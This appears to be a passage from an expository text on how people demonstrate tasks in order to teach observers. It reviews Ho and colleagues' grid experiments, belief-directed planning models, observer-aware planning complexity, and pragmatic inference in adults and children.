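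Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-by-five grid that contains puddles. An expert takes one of many shortest routes to a goal and happens to miss every puddle. The algorithm infers that puddles are worse than dry ground, because this makes the observed route more probable than the other shortest routes. The same inference can go wrong with coloured tiles. If orange and cyan are both safe but an efficient route doesn't cross cyan, the algorithm will tend to mark cyan as dangerous. The demonstrator can prevent this mistake by taking a detour through both colours.

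For each reward function, Ho and colleagues measured the distance between the weights the algorithm learned and the true ones. The learned weights were closer to the true ones with Show paths than with Do paths, whether people or the two models had produced the paths. They plot the distances but report neither the size of the improvement nor a significance test for it, so the result supports only the direction of the effect. The Show paths helped this algorithm even though they were not designed for it. The teaching model plans for a learner who is choosing among eight reward functions, whereas this algorithm searches a continuous range of weights.

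So the algorithm learned more from the people who fitted its assumptions less well, because it closely resembles the literal observer whom a belief-directed demonstrator has in mind. It treats a step onto orange as evidence that orange is safe, which is the conclusion the demonstrator wanted an observer to draw. Her behaviour is improbable under the algorithm's model of her, but the ways it departs from that model lead the algorithm to the right answer. A false model of the demonstrator can therefore do less harm than one might expect, provided that her own picture of the learner is roughly correct. The people in this experiment had such a picture, although they were demonstrating for a human partner and knew nothing about the algorithm.

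Ho and colleagues did not let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. The most favourable conclusion it could reach about the other tiles was therefore that they carried no penalty, which was true of the orange and cyan ones. Taken literally, stepping back and forth between orange and cyan could suggest that the person enjoys both colours. An algorithm without this limit might have made that inference, and the experiment does not test how often that would happen.

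### What a list of whole paths leaves out

The teaching model requires a list of every candidate path. With four possible moves at each step, there are up to 262,144 sequences of nine moves and about 10¹⁵ sequences of 25. The fitted models included paths of at most 7 to 11 steps, but some participants took more than 25. To include these people, Ho and colleagues converted the listed paths into a probability for each move at each square. That conversion discards the order of the moves, which is needed to distinguish a deliberate loop from aimless wandering.

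A list of fixed paths also works only where the result of every move is certain. If a step can fail, the demonstrator can choose her actions but not her path, and she needs a plan for what to do after a failure. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) replace the list with a planner that decides step by step, and fit this planner to the same participants' data.

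They also add a way to weigh the task's rewards against the value of being understood, which the first model lacks. In the first model, rewards matter only because the observer uses them to interpret a path. The exponent α controls how hard the demonstrator tries to be clear, but no term accounts for the reward she gives up to do so. This mattered little in the coloured-tile task, where the clearest paths usually sacrificed no reward. In the staples game, the human should send the mixed signal only when she gains more from it than she gives up, and a demonstrator who ignores what she gives up cannot tell when that is.

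## A demonstrator who plans over the observer's beliefs

A demonstrator can weigh being understood against losing points only if she values both on the same scale. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho and colleagues make this possible by treating the observer's belief as part of the situation she acts in, alongside her position on the grid. In a 2021 psychology paper, *Communication in Action*, they tested a slightly extended version of this approach on the same data.

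### One move, two effects

For someone who is only doing the task, the state is the square she stands on. For a belief-directed demonstrator it is a pair (s, b), where s is the square and b is the observer's current belief, a probability for each candidate reward function. She has the same four moves as before. Each move takes her to a new square, and it also shifts the observer's belief by the literal observer's version of Bayes' rule:

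b′(R) ∝ P(a | s, R) × b(R)

P(a | s, R) is the softmax rule for someone merely doing the task. When the candidates also differ in where actions lead, the formula includes another factor for the outcome. In the coloured-tile task, every move succeeds, so that factor drops out.

Her reward for the step has two parts:

R\*(s, a, s′) + κ × [b′(R\*) − b(R\*)]

R\* is the true reward function, and the first part is the ordinary task reward. The second part rewards her for any rise in the observer's belief in R\* and penalizes her for any fall. The weight κ (kappa) is the number of points she would give up to move the observer from no belief in R\* to certainty. If κ is zero, she is an instrumental planner. The 2021 paper uses β for the same weight.

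The demonstrator then plans in the usual way and chooses among moves by her own softmax rule, so the model has two sets of noise settings. One set belongs to the imagined person doing the task and determines how the observer interprets each move. The other belongs to the demonstrator herself. The two sets need not be equal, and their fitted values are far apart.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that in an assistance game a human can plan optimally knowing only the state, the robot's belief and her own preferences. Ho and colleagues' demonstrator uses the same three things. But in the assistance game the value of informing the robot comes from what the robot later does with the information, whereas here κ sets that value directly. The value is also rather crude, because it depends only on how strongly the observer believes in the exact true reward function. The demonstrator earns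 as much when the observer is torn between the truth and a reward function that is wrong about one colour as when the alternative is wrong about all three.

### What a rise in belief is worth

Ho and colleagues used κ = 10 in their 2021 simulations. With that value, a step that loses the demonstrator 2 points is worth taking only if it raises the observer's belief in the truth by more than 0.2.

In the three-way choice from the first section, teaching the observer is just worthwhile. Reward A is true, straight on is worth 3, left is worth 1, and the observer's belief in A starts at 0.50. If the demonstrator goes left, she gives up 2 points and raises his belief to 0.73. That rise of 0.23 is worth 2.3 points, so she gains 0.3 overall. If the same choice comes up again, a second left would raise his belief only to 0.88. That is worth 1.5 points, less than the 2 she would give up, so she goes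 straight on.

Sometimes she has to look further ahead. Suppose the observer starts with a belief in A of only 0.15, and she will face the choice several times. Going left the first time earns her 1.7 points but loses her 2, so a demonstrator who considered only the next step would never do it. The second and third lefts earn 2.4 and 2.1, because the same evidence moves an undecided observer further than a sceptical one. Over all three, she earns 6.3 points and loses 6.

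Without discounting, the sum of the belief terms over a whole demonstration depends only on the observer's initial and final belief in the truth. If his belief goes from 0.13 to 0.40, slips to 0.35 and ends at 0.80, the changes are 0.27, −0.05 and 0.45. They sum to 0.67, which is the final belief minus the initial one. The intermediate values cancel, so the demonstrator cannot earn anything extra by confusing him and then correcting him. With eight equally likely reward functions, his belief starts at 0.125, so at κ = 10 she can earn at most 8.75 points by informing him, a little less than the 10 points for reaching the goal.

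Discounting changes this slightly, because early rises in the observer's belief count for more than later ones, so she prefers to inform him soon. With a discount factor of 0.95, she even gains a tenth of a point by raising his belief by 0.2 and lowering it by the same amount on the next step.

In the coloured-tile task, losing points would not help the demonstrator, because stepping on a dangerous tile suggests that it is safe. Her detours take extra time instead. With a discount factor of 0.95, two extra steps just before a 10-point goal reduce its value by about 1 point, so a short trip back across a colour boundary is worthwhile if it raises the observer's belief by roughly 0.1.

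### Why she repeats herself

Although only the final belief matters, the demonstrator crosses the same boundary three times because the observer expects people to make mistakes. One step onto orange might have been a slip, but three probably were not. The table shows how strongly an initially undecided observer believes that orange is safe after he sees someone step onto it one, two or three times when a white tile would have served equally well.

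| Temperature the observer expects | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Repeating a step adds nothing for an observer who expects almost perfect choices, because the first step already convinces him. An observer who expects very noisy choices learns less from each step, but he learns nearly as much from the third as from the first. In their 2018 simulations, Ho and colleagues gave people doing the task a temperature of 0.08, but had the demonstrator plan for an observer who expects a temperature of 3. They chose these values to make the simulated paths look like human ones. To produce human-looking repetition, they had to assume that the observer expects far more error than people doing the task make.

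The 2021 version adds a second source of error, a small probability of picking any move at random. At a low temperature, the softmax rule alone makes a serious mistake almost impossible. The random moves give such a mistake a minimum probability, so even an observer who expects careful choices keeps some doubt after a single step.

Repetition also appears under a different reward. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) penalize a simulated agent at every step according to how far the observer's belief is from the truth. One of their mazes has three possible goals, and the observer can see the agent only in a single row. An agent bound for the left-hand goal walks to the leftmost visible square and returns to it several times before heading to the goal. It doesn't do this when the remaining walk is short, since a wrong belief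 would then add little penalty. Lepers and colleagues also had to add a small penalty for each move, because once the observer was nearly convinced, the penalty for the remaining doubt gave the agent little reason to finish. Ho and colleagues' demonstrator doesn't need that correction because it is rewarded for changes in belief, so once the observer is convinced, only reaching the goal brings more reward.

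### The belief is someone else's

The demonstrator knows the true reward function, so its problem differs from the coordinator's problem in an assistance game, which is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with that function as the hidden part.

The comparison fails because the demonstrator already knows which colours are safe, and the belief in her state is the observer's. This affects the mathematics as well as the interpretation. In a POMDP, the value of any fixed plan is an average over the hidden possibilities, weighted by the actor's belief. If we plot the best achievable value against that belief, the curve can dip below the straight line between its two endpoints, where the actor is certain, but it can never rise above that line. This is because an actor who is unsure cannot expect to do better than one who will learn the truth before acting. Standard POMDP algorithms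 rely on this shape.

The demonstrator's value curve can bulge in the middle, where the observer is uncertain. Suppose she has one move left in the three-way choice with κ = 10. If the observer is already certain, rightly or wrongly, no single move will change his mind, so she goes straight and collects 3. If his belief in the truth is 0.38, going left raises it by 0.24 and brings her total to about 3.4. Going left is better whenever his belief lies between roughly 0.19 and 0.61. She gains most from an observer who can still be persuaded, whereas a POMDP actor gains most from being certain herself. Lepers and colleagues point out that in problems of this kind the value can also jump at particular beliefs.

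Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, study a wider class of problems, in which an actor's reward can depend in any way on what an observer believes about her. The class includes a self-driving car that brakes early to show a pedestrian that it will stop, and an agent that wants to hide its goal. They conclude that neither this class nor the class of POMDPs contains the other. On deception, they warn that most formulas for the observer's belief assume the actor does not know she is being watched, and that an observer who suspects manipulation will not follow them. An observer who knows he is being taught has a similar reason to depart from the literal reading, and a later section covers what he can learn by doing so.

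### How to compute a plan

The observer's beliefs vary continuously, so the demonstrator's planning problem has infinitely many states. Ho and colleagues solve an approximate version with finitely many. Even this version can be very large. With eight reward functions, a regular grid that records each probability in steps of 0.1 has 19,448 points, and one with steps of 0.01 has about 26 billion. The planner must compute a value for each point at every square.

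Ho and colleagues avoid most of these points by keeping only the beliefs that an observer is likely to reach. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start with equal belief in all eight reward functions.
2. Collect the beliefs that a literal observer passes through while watching either simulated people do the task under each reward function or the real participants.
3. For each square, stored belief and move, calculate the updated belief and replace it with the nearest stored one.
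4. Solve the resulting finite problem exactly by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the values of later states to those of earlier ones.

The first three steps do not depend on which reward function is true, so the same map of beliefs can be used for every trial. The approximation is less accurate when the stored beliefs are far apart. If a move shifts the observer's belief only a little, the nearest stored belief may be the one the observer started with, and the planner will then treat an informative move as worthless.

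Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, use regular grids instead and prove guarantees for their algorithms, one of which concentrates on the states that look most promising. Large problems are impractical to solve exactly. Miura and Zilberstein prove that, even with a Bayesian observer, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any plan reaches a given value within a fixed number of steps. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the observer's belief. Each move can permanently rule out one hypothesis, so the belief records all the choices so far, and the final reward depends on whether those choices solve the puzzle. In their tests, an exact search limited to an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory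 failed on a small maze, while a method based on random simulations found better plans than ordinary task planning did.

### What this adds to choosing whole paths

The whole-path model also scores a path by what the observer believes after seeing it, but it does not penalise the demonstrator for ending at the wrong goal. A demonstrator who plans over beliefs loses the goal's points if she ends there.

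She can also make demonstrations of any length. The observer's belief records what she has already shown, so she can behave differently on two visits to the same square without a list that contains the whole loop. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a participant who had to show that only orange was dangerous, and who went back and forth over particular boundaries in a particular order. Her actions followed no consistent policy based on her square alone, but they could have followed one fixed rule based on both her square and the observer's belief. Such a rule is something like the stationary policy that Ramachandran and Amir assumed, but an algorithm has to track the belief to recover it.

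### Does the model fit what people did?

Ho and colleagues fitted the planner to the paths from the coloured-tile experiment and tested whether it described those paths better than the same planner with the teaching removed.

In the 2018 analysis, Ho and colleagues removed the teaching by setting the temperature that the observer expects to 1,000. Such an observer learns nothing from the demonstrator's moves, so a demonstrator who plans for him has no reason to do anything except the task. They fitted the model with and without teaching to each person's path in each round and ran one test for each of the eight reward functions. The tests rejected the version without teaching for seven of the eight functions in the Show condition and for one in the Do condition. With eight tests at the usual 5% threshold, at least one false rejection would occur about a third of the time, so the single rejection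 in the Do condition is weak evidence of teaching.

The 2021 analysis fitted one set of parameters to all eight of a person's demonstrations. Its likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the log-probabilities that the two versions give to the observed moves. Extra parameters always improve the fit a little, and each useless one adds about 1 to the statistic on average. Ho and colleagues count three extra parameters per person, or 87 for each group of 29.

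| | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic for the whole group, 87 degrees of freedom | 100.78 | 391.60 |
| p-value | 0.15 | below 10⁻³⁹ |
| Average per person | 3.47 | 13.50 |

In the Do group, the teaching parameters improved the fit barely more than useless parameters would have. In the Show group, the moves of a person with the average statistic were about 850 times as probable under the version with teaching as under the version without it.

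These figures make it hard to explain the detours as carelessness. The version without teaching has its own temperature and its own chance of random moves. If people in the Show condition had just wandered more, raising those settings could have matched their behavior, and the teaching parameters would have added little. But the participants' extra steps went where a literal observer would learn from them. Random wandering does not depend on what an observer would still be unsure of, and it takes a person onto dangerous tiles as readily as back and forth between safe ones.

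The appendix of *Communication in Action* gives four extra parameters per person, not three. With four, the Do group's result would be even less remarkable, and the Show group's would still be overwhelming. A more serious problem is that the settings of the imagined observer have no effect on behaviour when κ is zero, and the textbook distribution for the statistic does not strictly apply in such cases. Ho and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They shuffled the Do and Show labels among the participants 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference between the group averages as large as the real one.

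The test was still easy in another respect, because the new planner was compared with one that does not teach. A person could follow a simple rule, such as "touch every safe colour, then touch it again to be sure", and produce many of the same paths without planning over anyone's beliefs. The comparison rules out noise as an explanation, but it cannot distinguish planning over beliefs from following such a rule. The 2018 paper also does not compare how well the new planner and the whole-path model fit the data, so the case for preferring the new planner rests on the wider range of behaviour it can describe.

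### What the individual estimates suggest

The fits also give each participant a value for κ and for the various kinds of noise. The averages are as follows.

| Parameter | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the observer's belief (κ) | 2.55 | 5.31 |
| Temperature of the person's own choices | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Temperature the observer expects | 2.20 | 1.64 |
| Person's own chance of a random move | 0.04 | 0.05 |
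| Chance of a random move the observer expects | 0.12 | 0.09 |

People in the Show condition put about twice as much weight on the observer's belief. They also planned for an observer who expects less noise and so learns more from each move. Both differences are barely significant, with p-values just under 0.05. At the Show group's average weight, a 2-point loss would be worth taking only if it raised the right belief by about 0.38, nearly twice the threshold at κ = 10. The weight varied widely between people, since the average's standard error of 1.35 across 29 people implies a standard deviation of about 7, which is larger than the average.

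The Do group's weight of 2.55 is not a sign that its members were teaching. κ cannot go below zero, so estimation errors push its average upwards, and the group's paths gave no good evidence that the teaching parameters were needed.

The weight on belief and the informativeness of actions were correlated in the Show group (r = 0.50), while the correlation in the Do group was weaker and not significant (r = 0.27). Ho and colleagues interpret this as a link between how much people want to communicate and how they represent the observer. They may be right, but the correlation could also come from fitting the model. Both parameters affect how much a given move is worth to a demonstrator, so a change in one estimate can offset a change in the other.

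People in the Show condition made choices with a temperature of about 0.2, but planned as if the observer expected a temperature of 1.6, more than seven times as high. They may have underestimated how clear their moves were, or the higher temperature may reflect something the model leaves out.

### Certain about an uncertain observer

The model assumes that the demonstrator knows the observer's starting belief and exactly how every move will change it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, and suggest that a demonstrator who is uncertain about the observer's state of mind could behave in ways the model cannot explain.

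Repetition could easily be an example. Suppose the observer expects almost no noise, so that one step onto orange convinces him, but there is a 30% chance that he looks away during any given step. After the first step, his belief is still 0.50 if he looked away, and otherwise he is certain. A second step then raises his expected belief by about 0.1, which is worth 1 point at κ = 10. A demonstrator who was sure he was watching would have no reason to take the second step. Two people could therefore make the same loop, one because she thinks he expects mistakes and the other because she isn't sure he was looking. If a model leaves out inattention, fitting it to either person's behavior can only yield an observer who expects a lot of noise.

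Another limit is that Ho and colleagues offer a *computational-level* account, which describes the problem people are solving and what a good solution looks like, but not the mental steps that lead to it. They expect people to use shortcuts like the ones that make ordinary planning manageable, such as breaking a task into parts or ignoring irrelevant details, rather than work backwards through thousands of possible beliefs. They leave open which shortcuts people use and whether the brain uses the same machinery for ordinary planning and for planning over an observer's beliefs. This matters more to an engineer when a robot must interpret demonstrations unlike those in the experiment, because a person's shortcut and the ideal plan may then lead to different actions.

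The observer in this model also never acts. Miura and Zilberstein list a passive observer among the assumptions that make such problems simpler than a full model of two agents who each reason about the other. Ho and colleagues leave exchanges between teacher and learner to future work. Real learners ask questions, frown, and try the task themselves. A parent who sees that her child has lost track of the loop can show him that part again, without having to infer his confusion from a formula.

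## The jumper-tile experiment: taking risks to reveal how the world works

The coloured-tile experiment could not distinguish a demonstrator who plans over an observer's beliefs from one who follows a simple rule, such as touching every safe colour. For a harder test, Ho and colleagues designed a second experiment in *Communication in Action*, with a task in which different ideas about the observer lead to different demonstrations. The demonstrators already shared their goals with the observer and had to show him how part of the world works.

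Ho and colleagues motivate the experiment with the example of a bad can opener. Someone can show a friend how to use it by exaggerating each squeeze and turn, and the friend may understand how can openers work even if this one ruins the can. The friend has to pay attention to what the demonstrator is trying to do, because the result alone would be misleading. The experiment tests whether demonstrators count on observers to do this, or only to see what happens.

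### The game

A player starts at the bottom of a grid and tries to reach a yellow goal worth 50 points. She loses 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. When she steps off a green "jumper" tile, she may fly over the next square and move two squares instead of one. The probability of this is 3/4 in rounds where the jumpers are strong and 1/4 in rounds where they are weak.

Eighty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first explored 16 practice grids and had to work out whether the jumpers in each were strong or weak, winning 50 points for a right answer and losing 50 for a wrong one. On every practice grid, trying a jumper carried some risk of landing on red. Ho and colleagues then put 39 people in the Do condition and 41 in the Show condition. Everyone played the same eight grids twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones, and knew which kind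 they had. Some grids had routes that were better if the jumpers were strong, some had routes that were better if they were weak, and others had routes that suited both.

People in the Show condition also expected a partner to watch each round and say whether the jumpers were strong or weak. They won 50 points if the partner was right and lost 50 if he was wrong. Teaching could also lose them points, because they lost one point for every extra step and ten for a bad landing, whereas detours across safe squares in the coloured-tile task had no penalty.

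### What a risky jump reveals

Suppose a red tile lies directly beyond a green one, and the player wants to reach the white tile behind the red one. If she tries to jump, the expected penalty for landing on red is 2.5 points when the jumpers are strong and 7.5 when they are weak. If taking a detour instead would lose her between 2.5 and 7.5 points, jumping is a good bet only if she believes the jumpers are strong.

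More exactly, she loses 1 point for the jump and, if it fails, another 11 points, 10 for the red tile and 1 for the step off it. The average loss is therefore 3.75 points with strong jumpers and 9.25 with weak ones. Walking around the red tile takes four steps and loses 4 points. With strong jumpers the two routes are almost equally good, so someone who is only doing the task might take either. With weak jumpers, walking is better by more than 5 points.

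An observer who understands this learns from the attempt before he sees where she lands. If he assumes she chooses between the two routes by the softmax rule with a temperature of 2, he expects her to jump 53% of the time when the jumpers are strong and 7% when they are weak. The landing gives him more evidence, since a two-square jump is three times as likely with strong jumpers and a one-square jump is three times as likely with weak ones. An observer who only tallies outcomes uses the landing and ignores the choice. The table shows the probability each observer assigns to the jumpers being strong, if both start at 0.50.

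| What the player does | Observer who infers intentions | Observer who tallies outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps and clears the red tile | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Tries to jump and lands on red | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Walks round the red tile | 0.33 | 0.50 |

After a failed jump, the two observers reach opposite conclusions. The one who infers intentions still thinks the jumpers are probably strong, because the demonstrator would be unlikely to have taken the risk otherwise. The one who tallies outcomes saw a jumper carry someone only one square, so he concludes it is probably weak.

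The signal depends on what the observer assumes about her. As Ho and colleagues point out, he has to believe that she knows which kind of jumper she has and that she dislikes losing points. He also has to expect her to choose fairly carefully. At a temperature of 3, his belief after a failed jump would be only 0.54, and with much more noise than that, the evidence from the failure would outweigh the evidence from the attempt.

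When the jumpers are weak, the demonstrator can walk around the red tile, which informs only the first observer. She can also step off a green tile towards a white tile with a red tile behind it. A strong jumper would throw her onto the red tile three times in four, so stepping that way suggests that she believes the jumper is weak.

### Three simulated players

Ho and colleagues simulated a player who only does the task and two players who also teach. Both teachers use the belief-directed planner from the coloured-tile study, but one plans for the literal observer, who infers intentions, and the other plans for an observer who tallies outcomes.

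Both simulated teachers jump more often than the player who just does the task, but only the teacher who plans for the literal observer takes more risky jumps.

For an observer who tallies outcomes, a jump is equally good evidence wherever it happens. If he sees three jumps that carry the player two squares and one that carries her a single square, his belief that the jumpers are strong rises from 0.50 to 0.90. His teacher can hop off a safe green tile, walk back and hop again, losing about 3 points each time. Using a red tile would lose her more points without making the lesson any clearer. For the literal observer, the red tile is a large part of what makes the jump informative, because when a player has nothing to lose by jumping, her choice to jump is weak evidence of what she expects to happen.

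So extra risky jumps are a sign of what demonstrators assume about their audience. A person who thinks her partner is only collecting statistics would still take a risky jump when it was a good shortcut, but she would have no reason to take extra ones for his benefit.

### What people did

In the analysis, a jump is any move that might carry the player two squares, and a risky jump is one that might land her on red. People in the Show condition made 0.71 more jumps per round than people in the Do condition, or about 11 more over the game. The standard error is 0.14, which puts the difference at roughly 0.4 to 1 jump per round. Both simulated teachers predict such an increase.

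Jumps were also more likely to be risky in the Show condition. The log-odds that a given jump was risky were 0.98 higher (standard error 0.24), so the odds were about 2.7 times as high. For example, if one in five jumps were risky among people doing the task, two in five would be risky among people showing it. This is the result that the model of a teacher with a tallying observer does not predict.

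Ho and colleagues also used data from both conditions to compare two regressions that predict which jumps were risky. The smaller regression contains the rate of risky jumps that the teacher of a tallying observer would produce on each grid with each kind of jumper. The larger one adds the rate for the teacher of a literal observer, to test whether it predicts anything more. The comparison is demanding because both simulated teachers take a risky jump when it is a good shortcut, so the larger regression can do better only where their choices differ. Ho and colleagues conclude that only the full planner, which expects the observer to infer intentions, predicts how people convey the way the jumpers work.

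The training phase suggests another possible explanation for the rise in risky jumps. Everyone had learned about jumpers by taking risks, because the practice grids allowed nothing else. A person showing a partner how jumpers work might repeat the kind of move that had taught her, without considering how he would interpret it. Someone acting from this habit would take risks wherever a red tile was nearby, including jumping over red tiles with a weak jumper. A belief-directed demonstrator would mostly take the risks that make sense for her kind of jumper. Either could produce the overall rise in risky jumps, but the regressions help distinguish them because their predictions vary with the grid and the kind of jumper.

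Ho and colleagues also fed the recorded paths to a simulated literal observer, whose final belief in the right kind of jumper was 0.08 higher after Show paths than after Do paths. The gain is modest, probably because playing well on a grid that favours strong or weak jumpers already reveals which kind the player has.

A risky jump that lowers a player's expected score by 3 points makes up for that loss if it raises her partner's chance of answering correctly by 3 percentage points, so the jumps should not be read as a large sacrifice. The experiment shows, as the coloured-tile experiment could not, that people will risk points to be understood when they stand to gain from it. It did not test how much they would give up for a learner whose success earned them nothing.

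### The Do group fits the teaching model too

Ho and colleagues then fitted the belief-directed planner to each person's moves, with and without its teaching parameters, and compared the two versions with the same likelihood-ratio statistic they had used for the coloured tiles.

| | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic for the whole group | 174.27 | 1,328.24 |
| Degrees of freedom | 117 | 123 |
| Average statistic per person | 4.5 | 32.4 |
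| Weight on the observer's belief (κ) | 1.49 | 5.68 |
| Temperature the observer expects | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| Person's own chance of a random move | 0.03 | 0.18 |

For a person in the Show condition with the average statistic, the observed moves were about 11 million times as probable under the version with teaching as under the version without it. But the test also rejected the version without teaching for the Do group (p < 0.001), even though nobody had asked those people to show anything. In the coloured-tile experiment, the test had not rejected that version for the Do group.

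Part of the answer may again lie in whether the teaching model has three or four extra parameters per person. The 117 degrees of freedom correspond to three for each of the 39 people. Four each would give 156 degrees of freedom, and the same statistic would have a p-value of about 0.15.

The better fit could also be real even if no one was teaching. A player with strong jumpers might simply enjoy jumping, or overrate her chances of clearing a red tile. Her moves would then unintentionally show an observer that the jumpers are strong. The task-only planner can only treat her extra jumps as noise, while the teaching model can explain them with a small weight on the observer's belief.

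The comparison between the groups is better supported. When Ho and colleagues repeated their label-shuffling test, again no shuffle produced a gap between the average statistics as large as the real one. The test works even if the Do group made some informative moves, because a taste for jumping that both groups shared would raise both averages. The result supports the claim that instructing people to show changes their behaviour in a way that the teaching model captures and the task-only model misses.

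This result does not support using the fit to decide whether a particular person was teaching, because a robot that tested one player at a time could mistake an enthusiastic jumper for a teacher. The fits also don't show which observer people had in mind, since they only compare teaching a literal observer with not teaching at all. The evidence on that question comes from the risky jumps.

Ho and colleagues compared two teaching parameters between the groups. The weight on the observer's belief differed clearly, but how informative people expected their actions to be did not (p = 0.33). So people in the Show condition seem to have cared more about being understood, without imagining a different sort of observer.

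How much they cared is harder to express in points. Ho and colleagues gave their simulated teachers a weight of 5, which they describe as commensurate with the reward for the goal. The goal is worth 50 points, so one unit of weight presumably stands for 10 points. If so, the average person in the Show condition would have given up about 57 points to take an observer from no belief in the truth to certainty.

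The last row of the table shows that, in the Show condition, the best-fitting planner had to treat 18% of moves as random, six times the rate in the Do condition and more than three times the rate for people showing the coloured tiles. Both versions of the planner allow random moves, so this does not explain the advantage of the version with teaching. But it suggests that the model's plan does not account for a good part of what people did to show their partners how the jumpers work.

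Some of that remainder may come from rules of thumb. A person can decide to "make the move that would be silly if the jumpers were weak" without tracking anyone's probabilities. She would still rely on her partner to infer her intentions, which is the assumption the risky jumps were meant to test, but the calculation would be much easier than the planner's. A later paper by Harootonian, Niv and colleagues including Ho, *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* (2024), reports that people use both planning and heuristics when they teach, and adapt how they think to avoid mental effort. A fuller study, *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, describes how working out what a learner knows can make teaching highly effective but is demanding, while simpler rules let a teacher avoid much of the work.

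## How people and children learn from a demonstration they know is meant for them

A partner who sees a player make a risky jump can learn from it by working out what she was trying to do. He can learn more if he also knows that she is jumping for his benefit. Ho and colleagues compare this to hearing a friend say "I ate some of the pizza." The statement is true even if the friend ate the whole pizza, but the listener expects some to be left because the friend could have said "all" and didn't.

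### Reading an action as a message

A *pragmatic observer* assumes that the demonstrator is choosing her actions to inform a literal observer. He still uses Bayes' rule, but he takes the probability of each action from the belief-directed planner instead of the task-only one:

b_P′(R) ∝ P_show(a | s, b_L, R) × b_P(R)

Here b_P is his own belief and b_L is the belief a literal observer would hold at the same point. He has to track both, because a demonstrator's next move depends on what she thinks a literal observer has already learned.

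In the three-way choice from the first section, seeing someone go left raised a literal observer's belief in reward A to 0.73. Suppose a pragmatic observer thinks the demonstrator is making a single choice, with a temperature of 1 and a weight of κ = 10 on being understood. If A is true, going left is worth 3.3 points to her, compared with 3 for going straight on. If B is true, going left earns nothing and misleads a literal observer, so it is worth −2.3. She would therefore go left 58% of the time under A and 0.2% of the time under B. A pragmatic observer who sees her go left is more than 99% sure of A.

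Both observers think A is more likely, but the pragmatic one is much more confident because he knows she wanted a literal observer to think so. He can also explain why she gave up 2 task points. A literal observer sees going left as a mistake she should make about one time in nine if A is true, while a pragmatic observer sees it as her most likely choice.

The observer can also learn from what the teacher leaves out, as the listener did from not hearing "all". When someone stepped onto a white tile instead of an equally good orange one, a literal observer's belief that orange is dangerous rose only to 0.64. With the settings just used, a pragmatic observer's belief rises to 0.99, because a teacher would almost certainly have stepped on orange if it were safe.

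That confidence depends on her really being a teacher. Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer that is unsure of this and infers from her moves both what she knows and whether she is trying to convey it. The recorded paths gave this observer some evidence of the person's intention. Its belief that the person meant to inform it was 0.09 higher after Show paths than after Do paths in the coloured-tile task, and 0.17 higher in the jumper task.

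### What adults learned from the recorded paths

Ho and colleagues tested human observers on all 464 coloured-tile demonstrations, eight from each of the 58 demonstrators. Each observer watched one demonstration, judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Observers won or lost 5 cents per judgement. Half of them read that their partner knew they were watching and "is trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous", while the other half read nothing about the partner's intentions. Two observers judged each demonstration under each set of instructions, for a total of 1,856 observers.

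For the jumper tiles, Ho and colleagues recruited 320 observers. Each observer watched all 16 rounds by one demonstrator, with unlimited replays, and judged whether the jumpers in each round were strong or weak. Again, half the observers read that the demonstrator was trying to show them this.

The table gives the effect of each factor on the odds of a correct judgement.

| | Coloured tiles | Jumper tiles |
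|---|---|---|
| Watching a Show path instead of a Do path | 1.49 | 2.46 |
| Reading that the partner is trying to teach | 1.14 | 0.99 |

Ho and colleagues describe these effects as multiplying accuracy, but the figures are odds ratios, so accuracy changes by less than they imply. If an observer would otherwise be right 75% of the time, a ratio of 1.49 raises accuracy to 82% and a ratio of 1.14 raises it to 77%. For the jumper tiles, they report a ratio of 2.31, but their coefficient of 0.90 gives 2.46.

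In both experiments, the demonstrator's actions mattered much more than the observer's knowledge of her intentions. The instructions had a barely significant effect in the coloured-tile experiment (p just under 0.05), and the true ratio is plausibly between about 1.0 and 1.3. The instructions raised confidence by 3.6 points, slightly more than Show paths did (3.3), but Show paths improved accuracy far more.

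The instructions had no detectable effect on accuracy or confidence in the jumper experiment. Ho and colleagues suggest that observers had less to gain from the instructions because they were choosing between two possibilities instead of eight, and the Show paths already made the answer fairly clear. Their simulated pragmatic observer also did little better than the literal one on these paths. The result is consistent with the coloured-tile experiment, since the data are compatible with ratios from about 0.8 to 1.2, which include 1.14.

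The comparison may also understate how much pragmatic interpretation helps. Observers who read nothing about their partner's intentions could still guess them, and someone who sees a player hop back and forth over the same tile may well suspect that the player is teaching. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, varied whether the communicator acted intentionally. In six experiments with 231 adults, they found that people drew pragmatic inferences from non-linguistic actions as well as words, and did so more often when the communication was intentional.

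### Magnetic blocks

Ho and colleagues also applied their model to three published studies of infants and children. They knew the results when they built the models, and they gave each study its own list of hypotheses, starting beliefs and possible actions. They checked that the main patterns held over a range of settings, but compared only the direction of effects, not their size. The fits therefore show that pragmatic interpretation could produce these results, which is much weaker than predicting them in advance.

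In a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, an experimenter tidied a table in front of 3- and 4-year-olds. The objects included paperclips and a wooden block with tape on it, which the children had heard called a "blicket". The block ended up on the paperclips, which stuck to it. Some children saw the experimenter apparently drop it and say "Oops!" Others saw him place it there on purpose without engaging the children. A third group saw him place it on purpose after saying "Look, watch this". The children then received blickets and paperclips to play with, but none of these blickets was magnetic.

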